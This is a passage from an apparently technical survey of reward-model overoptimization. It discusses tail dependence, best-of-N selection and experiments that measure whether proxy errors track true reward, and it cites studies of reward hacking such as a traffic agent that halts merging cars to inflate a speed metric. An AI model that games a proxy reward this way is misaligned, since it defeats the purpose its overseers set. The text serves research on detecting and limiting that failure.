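To apply standard extreme-value methods to a candidate pool, the experimenter computes the residuals, then ranks the residuals and the gold rewards separately within each prompt. The number of responses per prompt limits how far into the tail the ranks can reach. With 50 responses, the most extreme group is the top 2%. Under independence, the response with the largest residual has a 1 in 50 chance of also having the lowest gold reward, so 1,000 prompts should give about 20 such cases.

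Next, the experimenter plots the estimates of χ(r) and χ̄(r) as r rises from, say, 0.9 toward 1, with one pair of plots for each combination. The R function chiplot, which *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) describes, draws such plots with approximate standard errors. These standard errors assume independent observations, so resampling whole prompts is better for a candidate pool. A curve for χ(r) that levels off above zero suggests tail dependence. If the curve keeps falling, that suggests χ = 0, and χ̄(r) then shows whether any weaker dependence remains. Convergence can be slow. For the normal copula with correlation 0.5, χ̄(r) has a limit of 0.5 but is only 0.38 at the 99th percentile and 0.42 at the 99.99th.

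Fitting copulas to the ranks can help with extrapolation. If a t copula with few degrees of freedom fits much better than a normal copula, that is evidence of tail dependence. But the fit depends mostly on typical responses, and a t copula with zero correlation forces tail dependence to be equally strong at high and low true reward. The fit could therefore miss a reward model that makes large errors only on bad responses.

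To see how many joint extremes we would expect if the residuals were independent of true reward, we can shuffle the residuals within each prompt, as in the distance covariance test, and recount them after each of perhaps 1,000 shuffles.

The main obstacle is getting enough responses. Under independence, the probability that a response is in both the top 1% of errors and the bottom 1% of true rewards is 0.01², or 1 in 10,000. A pool of 10,000 responses would contain one such joint extreme on average, and a pool of a million would contain 100. With 10,000 responses, the experimenter needs at least four joint extremes to reject independence at the 5% level. Even if the true rate were five times the rate under independence, the pool would contain four or more only 73% of the time. A shortage is impossible to detect in a pool of this size, because a count of zero has a 37% chance under independence.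 With a million responses, an excess of 30% would usually be detectable. The 256,000 responses that Wang and colleagues scored for each policy would give about 26 joint extremes under independence.

Strong dependence can be detected with far less data. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, 10,000 responses would contain about 63 joint extremes instead of the one expected under independence. The experimenter can also relax one of the thresholds. If error and true reward are independent, 20 of 10,000 responses should be in both the top 1% of errors and the bottom fifth of true rewards, and twice that number would be easy to detect.

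Noise in the gold reward produces false joint extremes of the harmful kind, just as it produces a false correlation. In the earlier example of noisy gold, where the error is independent of V, using one gold label for both the ranking and the residual produces an average of about 4.6 apparent joint extremes in 10,000 responses. Using two labels with independent noise again removes the effect. If the gold reward has only a few levels, the experimenter may be unable to pick out a bottom 1%. For example, when half the responses are wrong, they all tie for the lowest reward. The experimenter then has to compare the tails of the error within each level.

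### Tail excess and the best-of-N curve

The nearest measure in actual use is the tail excess of Gui and colleagues. It uses proxy scores and gold rewards but never computes an error. Let Q(r) be the average true reward of responses whose proxy score is at rank r within their prompt. The tail excess above rank τ is

T(τ) = (1/(1 − τ)) ∫ (Q(r) − E[V]) dr, with r running from τ to 1.

In words, it is the average true reward among the top-ranked responses minus the average among all responses.

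The function Q determines the whole best-of-N curve. The highest rank among N random responses has density N·r^(N−1), so the average true reward under best-of-N is

A(N) = ∫ Q(r) · N · r^(N−1) dr, with r running from 0 to 1.

Gui and colleagues take the method of replacing scores with ranks from Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Because the method uses only ranks, rescaling the proxy with any increasing function doesn't change the result, and U and V no longer need to be put on one scale. A single pool of K responses is also enough to compute the curve for every N up to K. The response ranked j from the bottom is the highest-ranked in a random draw of N with probability C(j−1, N−1)/C(K, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

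Integrating the formula for A(N) by parts gives its exact link to the tail excess. For N ≥ 2,

A(N) − E[V] = N(N − 1) ∫ r^(N−2) · (1 − r) · T(r) dr.

The weights add up to 1, so the gain from best-of-N is a weighted average of tail excesses. For N = 16, the average r under these weights is 0.88, close to the cutoff for the top eighth of scores. As N grows, the weights shift toward the highest scores.

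Gui and colleagues prove that the best-of-N curve cannot have more turning points than Q, though it can have several if Q does. Khalaf and colleagues state that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, but this needs a further condition, such as Q having at most one turning point. The curve has two, for example, when Q is 0.2 in the lower half of the ranks, 0.7 from there to the 90th percentile, 0.2 from there to the 99th, and 0.4 in the top 1%. The average true reward then rises from 0.40 at N = 1 to 0.51 at N = 3, falls to 0.27 around N = 34, and climbs back toward 0.4.

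Tail excess reflects both dependence and tail shape. If the error is independent and heavy-tailed, as in Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues, T(τ) goes to zero as τ approaches 1. It also goes to zero for some light-tailed errors that depend on V, such as a normal error with standard deviation 2·exp(−V²). An experimenter can't distinguish these cases from tail excess alone. Positive values are also ambiguous, since they can come from independent light-tailed errors or from larger errors on good responses.

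A negative value is more informative because, if it is reliable, it refutes independence. T(τ) equals E[V | U ≥ t] − E[V], where t is the score at rank τ, so the earlier argument about selection on U applies. Random labelling mistakes don't change this conclusion. If a checker rejects 10% of correct answers regardless of their scores, both averages shrink by 10%, which leaves the sign unchanged. Only mistakes related to the proxy score could reverse it.

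### Results on public candidate pools

Gui and colleagues applied the measure to PPE, a public benchmark with 32 responses per prompt. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks: competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU-Pro), Python programming (MBPP+) and instruction following (IFEval). For each of the 65 combinations of model and task, they compared each prompt's four highest-scoring responses with all 32.

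Six combinations had negative tail excess, all in programming. For three of the reward models, any selection made results worse. Best-of-32 returned a correct program less often than a random pick did, by 17.1 percentage points for InternLM2-7B, 16.5 for Starling-7B and 7.6 for Nemotron-340B, and the confidence intervals excluded zero. The error in these three cases therefore cannot have been independent of correctness.

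However, these three models and a fourth, InternLM2-1.8B, tended to prefer incorrect programs throughout, so the cause was not confined to the extremes. Their rank accuracy, measured here on pairs of a correct and an incorrect response to the same prompt, was below 50%. The remaining two models, Eurus-RM-7B and Skywork-Llama-8B, had rank accuracy slightly above 50%, which is closer to a failure specific to the top scores. But their tail excesses were small (−0.014 and −0.028), and the value for Eurus became +0.003 when Gui and colleagues increased the group size from four responses to eight.

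The incorrect programs with top scores were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more likely to contain documentation and explanatory text. This is consistent with reward models overrating presentation, but the comparison cannot establish that presentation caused the high scores.

The other 59 combinations had no negative tail excess in the top eighth of scores. Their errors could still be dependent, and 32 responses per prompt were too few to examine the tail beyond roughly the top 3%.

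Gui and colleagues also tested whether tail excess predicts where limiting N helps. They split each combination's prompts in half, measured tail excess on one half, and used that same half to choose a limit on N if the excess was negative. Then they measured the gain over best-of-32 on the other half. Repeating this with the halves swapped gave 130 tests in total, and limiting N clearly helped in nine. The AUC in the table is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen test where the limit helped above one where it did not, so guessing gives 0.5.

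| Predictor | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low tail excess | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Low rank accuracy | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
| Spread of the top proxy scores | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

With only nine positive cases, the difference between the first two predictors could easily be due to chance. Ordinary rank accuracy would have identified nearly the same problems. The third predictor uses no gold reward and did no better than guessing.

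Much larger pools exist for tasks with checkable answers. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six reward models to score an existing dataset with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem and a generating model. In about 71% of cases, correct responses had the higher average score and incorrect ones had the larger variance. If the scores in each group were normally distributed, best-of-N would eventually select wrong answers in all of those cases as N increased.

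The measured curves are less alarming. For the Skywork reward model built on Qwen3-8B, accuracy over all problems rose from 33.5% at N = 32 to 39.5% at N = 8,192, and it also rose for three other reward models. One reason may be that low scores contribute to variance as much as high ones. On school mathematics problems, the scores from five of the six reward models had a longer lower tail than upper tail, for both correct and incorrect responses. Very low scores for some wrong answers would increase the variance without making any wrong answer more likely to be selected.

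On the problems that Yano and colleagues classified as showing reward hacking, accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9% over the same range with the same reward model. But a draw of 8,192 responses from a pool of 10,000 includes the pool's highest-scoring response more than half the time, so the result for each problem at that N depends largely on one response. Selecting problems where accuracy fell therefore favours those where that response happened to be wrong.

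### What proxy scores alone can reveal

Estimating the danger from the distribution of proxy scores would be convenient, since every response has a score. In the tail measurements described earlier, Kwa and colleagues compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and computed the Hill estimator, a standard measure of tail weight. The estimator averages log(U/u₀) over the k highest scores U, where u₀ is the next score below them. If P(U > x) falls like 1/x^a, the estimate approaches 1/a.

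When Starling 7B-alpha scored text generated by Llama 7B-chat, the Hill estimate never stabilized, and the scores looked close to normal with a longer lower tail. Its scores of random tokens were harder to interpret. They had one outlier and a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of the range, which would correspond to a tail of 1/x⁵. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the generated text because a chat model is a more realistic base policy than random tokens.

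Adding a constant to every score changes the Hill estimate, even though a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. For a Pareto distribution with P(U > x) = 1/x³, the estimate from the top 1% of scores is 0.33. Adding 10 to every score lowers the estimate to 0.13, which would imply a tail of about 1/x^7.6.

Since random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for ordinary output, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and an average reward only about 0.019 higher (the paper prints 0.026, but its figures multiply to 0.019). Best-of-N has the same KL divergence when N is 1.7 million. The search therefore didn't find the enormous rewards at low KL divergence that would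 cause catastrophic Goodhart, although a better search might.

None of these measurements could reveal dependence, because U can have the same distribution whether V tends to rise or fall with it. Let V and W be independent standard normal variables. If U = V + W, the error is W, which is independent of V, and true reward rises by half a unit on average for each extra unit of proxy reward. If U = −V + W, the error is −2V + W, and true reward falls by half a unit on average for each extra unit of proxy reward. In both cases U is normal with variance 2. Yano and colleagues make the related point that best-of-N can keep improving under a heavy-tailed proxy if the correct responses have the heavier upper tail.

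Some selection methods nevertheless rely on scores alone. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust how cautiously they select for each prompt. They scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and apply a version of the Hill estimator to the distances from 1, using the top √N scores. The result, κ, is large when many responses score close to the maximum. Hsu and colleagues call this a heavy tail, though a bounded score cannot be heavy-tailed in the usual sense. They then set

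α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

and choose a response with probability proportional to (1 + (α − 1)U/β)^(1/(α−1)), where κ₀ is a reference value. When κ is small, α is close to 1 and the weight is nearly exp(U/β), which strongly favours high scores. When κ is large, α approaches 2 and the weight becomes 1 + U/β, which favours them much less.

They tested the method on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with three base policies, four reward models and up to 1,024 responses per prompt. It generally reached a higher peak in true reward than a fixed cautious rule and avoided the later decline of best-of-N. But the estimate of κ is rough. If the assumed tail shape is right, its standard error is κ/√k for the top k scores, which is 18% of κ when N = 1,024 and 35% when N = 64. More fundamentally, κ is the same whether the responses near the maximum score are correct or incorrect, so it does not measure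 dependence, even though the results support the rule for the combinations tested.

Yano and colleagues also propose a way to limit N without labels. They fit two normal distributions to the scores for each problem and treat the one with the higher average as the correct responses. If the other has the larger standard deviation, they stop sampling at about

N = exp((μ₁ − μ₀)²/(2(σ₀ − σ₁)²)),

where μ₁ and σ₁ describe the higher group and μ₀ and σ₀ the lower one. This is roughly where the best score in the lower group catches up with the best score in the higher one. In the four sets of results described above, the rule saved 21% to 32% of the sampling at N = 8,192 and changed overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. It obtains information about correctness by assuming which group is correct. On this dataset, correct responses had the higher average in 89% of cases.

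### No finite pool rules out a later decline

Even with perfect gold rewards, a candidate pool supports conclusions only up to a certain amount of selection. Gui and colleagues prove that if two versions of Q agree everywhere except in the top share δ of ranks, their best-of-N curves differ by at most

(range of V) · (1 − (1 − δ)^N),

which is no more than N·δ times the range of V. The bound holds because best-of-N returns a response from the top share δ with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^N.

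Suppose the top one in a million scores all belong to the worst possible responses. A pool of 10,000 responses has a 99% chance of containing none of them, so best-of-10,000 loses at most 1% of the range of V on average. At N = 1,000,000, best-of-N returns one of these responses 63% of the time, and at N = 10,000,000 it almost always does. For any pool size and any margin of error, Gui and colleagues construct a Q that matches the observed curve within that margin up to that pool size, but at larger N brings best-of-N back to the average of unselected responses. Estimates of χ have the same problem, because χ is a limit that no sample reaches.

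For best-of-N, the bound also limits how far into the tail a developer needs to test. Someone who plans to use best-of-64 can ignore anything that happens only in the top millionth of scores, since it can lower the expected V by at most 0.0064% of V's range.

Reinforcement learning can produce rare responses far more often than best-of-N at the same KL divergence. Best-of-60,000, which has a KL divergence of about 10 nats, returns a one-in-a-million response 6% of the time. A different policy with the same KL divergence could produce such responses about 76% of the time by concentrating its probability on them. A best-of-N curve that keeps rising up to the limit of the pool is therefore weak evidence about what a trained policy with a similar KL divergence might produce.

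## Comparing errors before and after optimization

Whether a reward model's errors are independent of true reward depends on the distribution of responses. Each response's score, and therefore its error, is fixed, but optimization changes how often the response appears. Errors can therefore be independent of true reward among the base policy's responses but not among the optimized policy's, or the reverse. An experiment that measures the dependence before and after optimization needs a baseline, because selecting responses by proxy reward changes the relationship between error and true reward even when the two start out independent.

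### Dependence that selection creates

Suppose V and X are independent and standard normal, and U = V + X. Among the top 1% of responses by U, the correlation between V and X is about −0.82. These responses all have V + X above 3.29, and most are only slightly above it. Since V and X add up to nearly the same total for most of them, a response with a higher V usually has a lower X.

The size of the correlation follows from how much selection narrows the scores. Let w be the variance of the selected scores divided by the variance of all scores. In this example V − X is independent of U, so selecting on U does not change its variance, and the correlation between V and X becomes (w − 1)/(w + 1). For the top 1%, w is about 0.097. The same formula applies to the winners of repeated best-of-N selections:

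| N | Average V | Correlation of X and V | Correlation of U and V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.73 | −0.34 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 1.25 | −0.54 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 1.77 | −0.69 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | −0.78 | 0.33 |

True reward rises throughout, although the error becomes strongly correlated with it and the proxy seems to predict it less well. An experimenter who saw only the last two columns might wrongly conclude that optimization had broken the reward model.

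The exact KL-penalized optimum keeps V and X independent if they were independent before optimization, because its factor exp(U/β) is the product of a term in V and a term in X. In the normal example, β = 0.53 raises the average V to 1.88, the same as selecting the top 1%, but the correlation between X and V stays at 0 and that between U and V stays at 0.71.

An experimenter can use this fact without training anything, by weighting each response in a candidate pool by exp(U/β) and computing the weighted correlation between residual and gold reward within each prompt. If the error is independent of true reward, the correlation should stay near zero as β falls. The check works only while many responses share the weight, because at very small β almost all the weight goes to the highest-scoring response.

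### A shuffled baseline for best-of-N

For best-of-N, the experimenter can work out what independent errors would have produced and compare that with the real result. The method needs a candidate pool and has four steps:

1. Centre the proxy and gold scores within each prompt, fit a slope a that predicts proxy from gold, and compute the residuals.
2. Shuffle the residuals among the responses to the same prompt.
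3. Give each response an artificial proxy score, equal to a times its centred gold reward plus the residual it received in the shuffle.
4. Select by the artificial scores and compute the average gold reward for each N. Repeat the shuffle perhaps 1,000 times and average the curves.

The shuffled pool contains the same gold rewards and residuals as the real pool, including any extreme values, and differs only in how they are paired. The real curve minus the shuffled curve therefore estimates how dependence between gold reward and residual affects best-of-N.

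This effect can be large. In the earlier example of uneven spread, half of the responses have V = 0 and errors of +3 or −3, and the other half have V = 1 and errors of +1 or −1. After shuffling, all four errors are equally common at both values of V.

| N | Average V, real errors | Average V, shuffled errors | Effect of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | −0.06 |
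| 4 | 0.31 | 0.62 | −0.31 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.89 | −0.88 |

If the errors were heavy-tailed but independent of true reward, the real curve might also rise and fall, but the shuffled curve would do the same, and the difference between them would be close to zero. The shuffled baseline can therefore distinguish between the two main explanations for overoptimization in best-of-N.

Fitting the slope matters when the gold reward is noisy. In the running example, V, X and the gold noise have variances 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If the experimenter computes errors by subtracting gold from proxy, the shuffled baseline predicts a gain of 1.56 in measured gold reward at N = 16, but the real gain is 1.44, so independent errors look harmful. With a fitted slope of 0.8 the two gains agree, because normal residuals that are uncorrelated with gold are also independent of it. Non-normal noise, such as that from a checker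 that rejects some correct answers, can still produce a false difference. The problem does not arise when a gold reward model defines V.

No published study appears to have used the shuffled baseline on a reward model, although suitable pools of scored responses exist. Aouad and colleagues generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts and scored them with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and smaller proxies. For the four prompts they examined, the gold scores did not closely follow a normal distribution and had a longer lower tail. This would not affect the shuffled baseline, which assumes no particular distribution.

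### Comparing trained policies at equal proxy reward

Reinforcement learning can train a policy to often produce responses that no candidate pool contains. For example, best-of-N would need about 3 × 10¹³ responses per prompt to reach a KL divergence of 30 nats. The experimenter can't measure the reward model's errors on such responses by shuffling the residuals of base-policy responses, and therefore needs new responses from the trained policy, with gold labels.

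To separate new errors from the effect of selection, the experimenter can match each response from the trained policy with a base-policy response to the same prompt that has nearly the same proxy score U, then collect gold labels for both. If training only made high-scoring responses more common and did not favour any response over others with the same score, as is true of the exact KL-penalized optimum, it leaves the distribution of V at each value of U unchanged. The two groups should then have the same average gold reward. If the trained policy's average is 0.5 lower, its responses have errors that are 0.5 larger on average, because the proxy scores are equal. Training has then favoured responses that the reward model overrates more than it overrates the base policy's responses at the same score.

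Random noise in the gold labels averages out here because the experimenter matches on U instead of sorting by gold, but systematic mistakes remain. As described earlier, people misjudged a model's outputs more often after RLHF, so human raters might overrate the trained policy's responses, which would hide the difference.

The comparison also requires the scores of the base and trained policies to overlap. If every response from the trained policy scores above the whole base-policy pool, no responses can be matched. Saving checkpoints during training helps, since the scores at each checkpoint usually overlap with those at the previous one. Even with good overlap, the comparison only shows whether training changed the errors at a given score, so it can't establish whether the base policy's errors were independent of V.

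The closest published result uses averages instead of matched responses. Gao and colleagues plotted average gold reward against average proxy reward for both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. The two curves were much more alike than when plotted against KL divergence, but not identical. Reinforcement learning initially had lower gold reward than best-of-N at the same proxy reward, but later reached a higher peak. If E[V | U = u] were linear in u and both methods only reweighted responses by score, the curves would be identical, so either that relationship is curved or reinforcement learning changed which responses the policy produced at a given score.

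### The scaling-law experiments and the inference to dependence

The 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues is still the main evidence in arguments about whether reward model error depends on true reward. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as the gold model, which stood in for true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, kept 10% for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with best-of-N and with PPO, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

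With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the change in gold reward:

best-of-N: d · (α − β₁d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β₂ log d)

The constants α, β₁ and β₂ are fitted to the data, and α can differ between the two formulas. The best-of-N formula was chosen after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold reward well in tests up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β₁ and β₂, so optimizing against them made the gold reward peak later and higher. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for the 1.2-billion-parameter one, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same for both.

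If reward model errors were normal and independent of gold reward, gold reward under best-of-N would rise in proportion to the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. This maximum is close to 1.3 times d for every N from 10 to 60,000, so gold reward would follow an almost straight line in d. The αd term in the best-of-N formula has this shape, but independent normal errors cannot explain the −β₁d² term, which bends the curve downward. The formula also implies that gold reward returns to its starting value at four times the KL divergence of the peak, then keeps falling. Independence rules out a fall below the starting value for best-of-N, but extrapolating a fitted formula gives weaker evidence of such a fall than measuring it would.

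Kwa and colleagues infer from these results that error depends on true reward. They note that open reward models have light-tailed scores and that, by Theorem 4, gold reward should have kept rising instead of falling if errors were light-tailed and independent. They suggest that a reward model whose errors were unrelated to features people dislike might avoid the problem.

They allow two other explanations. A better search might find heavy tails in the open reward models too, or only OpenAI's reward models might have had them. The second is hard to dismiss because the evidence about tails and the evidence about overoptimization come from different reward models.

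The inference has another gap, concerning the shape of the errors, because Theorem 4 describes a limit and does not rule out a temporary fall in average V under best-of-N. Suppose V is standard normal, and the error is 10 for a random 1% of responses and 0 for the rest, independently of V. This could happen if a reward model gave a large bonus to an uncommon phrase unrelated to quality. The error is bounded and therefore light-tailed. Yet the average V under best-of-N rises to 1.54 at N = 20, falls to 0.83 at N = 200, and is back at 1.50 by N = 1,000. At N = 200, usually only one to three responses have the bonus, and best-of-N has to choose among them. By N = 1,000, it can choose among about ten. An experiment that stopped at N = 200 would show overoptimization even though the errors were light-tailed and independent of V.

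Errors that are independent of true reward before optimization stay independent at the exact KL-penalized optimum, so Cov(X, V) stays at zero as β falls, and E[V] can never fall. If that optimum exists, a fall in E[V] there would therefore refute independence, whatever the errors' distribution. Gao and colleagues' main experiments used best-of-N and PPO without an explicit KL penalty, neither of which is this optimum. When they added a penalty to PPO, its effect on gold reward was similar to stopping early.

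More recent experiments reproduce the rise and fall with other models. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the proxy reward kept rising during training while gold reward in several runs peaked and then flattened or declined. Overoptimization was most visible with a small proxy that agreed with gold on 73.6% of pairs, compared with 95.2% for a larger proxy. These rates measure how often a proxy errs but not how its errors vary with true reward.

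The September 2026 study by Aouad and colleagues examined how the peak's height depends on the amount of preference data. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached for any N up to 8,192. The peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, while log M explained 99.0%. The pattern also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

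Their theory explains why gains should level off. If gold rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, no policy with KL divergence K can gain more than σ√(2K), however good the proxy. A second limit depends on M, because the comparisons contain information about only a limited number of responses. But the theory does not predict that optimization will lower true reward, because its proxy is the expected true reward given the comparisons. A policy's expected proxy reward therefore equals its expected true reward, and raising one raises the other. The errors of such a proxy are correlated with true reward, so the theory shows that dependence can limit optimization without making it harmful. It does not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

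### Correlation before and after training

Several studies measure how the correlation between proxy and true reward changes with training. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine hand-written proxy rewards in four simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose management and an Atari game. Both the proxy and true rewards are formulas rather than trained reward models, so there is no noise in the true reward.

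For each agent size, one study measured the correlation between proxy and true reward at two checkpoints, one from the first 1% of training and the one with the highest proxy reward, using 30 runs of the simulation at each. The correlation was lower after training but still high, and only one traffic task had a negative correlation. However, more capable agents earned lower true reward in five of the nine cases. In the traffic task with the negative correlation, the proxy was the average speed of all cars and the true reward depended on commute times. Larger agents learned to stop the cars they controlled from merging onto the highway. This let the more numerous cars already on the highway drive faster, but the stopped cars never arrived.

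A lower correlation after training is weak evidence of dependence, because selection lowers the correlation even when the error is independent, as the first table shows. With only thirty runs, the estimate is also imprecise, and a measured correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.62 to 0.90. The more useful result is that a high correlation did not guarantee good outcomes. The correlation within each policy's outputs can be positive while the average true reward falls from one policy to the next. An experimenter therefore also has to compare the averages.

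*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with true reward on the distribution produced by a base policy. It defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that brings true reward below the base policy's level. In all five environments tested, the proxy correlated positively with true reward under the base policy, and the correlation broke down after optimization. One environment was RLHF, with a larger reward model supplying the true reward. There, the median true reward over five training runs was 16.37 for the base policy, 9.16 after training without regularization, and 16.81 after training with the best KL penalty.

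Their main theorem limits the damage without assuming independence. Scale U and V so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Then U = rV + R, where the residual R is uncorrelated with V and has variance 1 − r². Let χ² be the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (P(y)/Q(y) − 1)² over base-policy responses, for an optimized distribution P and a base distribution Q. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, optimization can raise the average of R by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), so

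gain in V ≥ (gain in U − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r.

For best-of-N, χ² equals (N − 1)²/(2N − 1). With a normal proxy and r = 0.8, the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.44 standard deviations of true reward at N = 4 and 0.19 at N = 16. If proxy and true reward were jointly normal, the actual gains would be 0.82 and 1.41. The lower bound is negative by N = 32, so even a strong correlation under the base policy guarantees a gain only under mild optimization.

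The bound covers only policies whose outputs the base policy can also produce. For outputs that the base policy never produces, true reward can be arbitrarily bad without changing the correlation, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out. A language model gives every response some probability, but many responses are too unlikely to appear in any realistic sample.

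True reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16, ending below its starting value. Independent errors cannot cause this under best-of-N or the exact KL-penalized optimum, but they might under unregularized reinforcement learning, which can favour some responses over others with the same score. The result is therefore consistent with errors that depend on true reward under the base policy, but it could also come from errors on responses that the base policy almost never produced.

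### Retraining the reward model as the policy moves

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats overoptimization as a change in the distribution of responses. A reward model usually cannot represent people's preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the responses in its data, which come from the base policy. A different approximation would be better for a later policy's responses, and more preference data from the base policy would not change that.

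They illustrate this with a small problem in which a response is a point in the plane. The reward model accurately ranked pairs of points from the initial policy, but it became less accurate as the policy moved, and true reward rose and then fell. Accuracy can also fall just because the responses have become more similar in quality, but here retraining the reward model for the new policy restored accuracy and allowed further improvement.

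Their correction reuses the original labels. It weights each labelled pair by how much more likely the current policy is than the base policy to produce both responses:

weight = π(a) · π(b)/(π₀(a) · π₀(b)),

where a and b are the two responses, π is the current policy and π₀ is the base policy. In a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter model, standard PPO produced summaries that the gold model preferred to the reference 62.9% of the time. The corrected method raised this to 73.6%, averaged over three training runs.

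It is less clear how much of this improvement came from correcting the errors. Raw weights vary widely, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 for language models. This turns a ratio of e¹⁰⁰ into about 1.1, so all the weights end up close to one. They also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the most recent policy instead of the base policy. In a separate test with one training run per method, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%.

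A change to the training algorithm can also affect how accurate an unchanged reward model is. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the harmful errors are those that put a response on the wrong side of the policy's average score, so that training makes a bad response more likely. Their method gives less weight to responses that would switch sides if the reward model's final layer changed slightly. The same reward model was more accurate during training with this method because the policy produced different responses.

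New labels can correct a reward model more directly, but the benefit may not last. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing training into k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, would raise the final gold reward by β₂·d·log k if the constants in their formula stayed the same. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a similar procedure that updates the proxy with new expert labels during training. The updates restored the proxy's agreement with the expert, but when the proxy learned only from numerical scores, the policy overoptimized it again within 200 training steps of each update. Proxies that also learned from written feedback were more robust.

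That paper also suggests checking a proxy without further training by centring both rewards within each prompt, multiplying them, and averaging the products over responses and prompts. The average estimates Cov(U, V) within prompts, which determines whether the next small step of ideal optimization will raise true reward.

### Logging true correctness during training

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, November 2026) contains the most detailed record of errors during training. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems, using a much larger model's estimate of the probability that each answer was correct as the reward. A program also checked each answer against the reference, and they recorded the result but did not use it for training. Each main run had 100 steps of 256 answers, so its log contains proxy and gold scores for 25,600 answers, sampled as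 the policy changed.

The first judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the share of correct answers throughout training. The gap was 0.09 to 0.13 for a second judge, built on the same underlying model but with its score read out differently. Training with the first judge raised accuracy on a separate set of 500 problems from 72.2% to 76.8%, nearly matching the 76.9% reached when the reference answers provided the reward. These results come from one training run per reward and cover only mathematics.

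The flat gap is a good sign for the judge, but it does not support independence. The gap is the average error under the current policy. If errors were independent of correctness, strong optimization would select for positive errors and raise this average. In the normal example, selecting the top 1% raises it from 0 to 1.88. With a perfectly calibrated judge, the average error is zero at every score (exactly 80% of answers scored 0.8 are correct, for example), so it stays at zero when the policy favours high scores. Yet this judge's errors must depend on correctness unless it is always certain and right, because a probability can only be too low for a correct answer and too high for a wrong one. We would therefore expect a flat gap from good calibration, or from optimization too mild to exploit the errors.

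In another run, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the base policy mostly failed. The judge was overconfident there: its average estimate was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. This could have happened even if the judge's errors on correct answers and on wrong answers had not changed. They had calibrated the judge on a set where 36% of answers were correct. If the scores for correct and wrong answers each keep the same distribution, but the share of correct answers falls to 17%, Bayes' rule implies that an answer with a score of 0.5 is correct only 27% of the time. The same reasoning predicts scores that are too low on a set where most answers are correct, which matches the direction of the gap in the main run.

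The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted is a more direct measure. It stayed at 9% to 10% throughout the run on hard problems, so there was no sign that the policy was learning to make more convincing mistakes. But the run lasted only 50 steps, and accuracy on the separate problems rose by 1.9 percentage points. Agnihotri and Kapoor say they will release every answer and reward. Other researchers could then compare the full score distributions of correct and incorrect answers at each stage of training, and match answers with equal scores from early and late in the run.

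## Experiments with errors of known structure

An experimenter who constructs the error does not have to estimate how it relates to true reward. The experimenter treats a gold reward as the true reward V, adds an error X with a chosen relation to V, optimizes the proxy U = V + X, and records how V changes. Noise in the gold reward is not a problem here because V is defined as the gold reward.

### Changing only the pairing

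If an experimenter compares independent normal errors with dependent heavy-tailed ones, a difference in outcome could come from the dependence or from the tails. The clearest comparison keeps the gold rewards and the errors the same and changes only which response gets which error.

Suppose half the responses have V = 0 and half have V = 1, and the proxy adds a 5-point bonus to 2% of all responses. The table gives the average V under best-of-N, calculated from the definitions, for three ways of assigning the bonus.

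| N | Only bad responses get the bonus | Bonus is independent of V | Only good responses get the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
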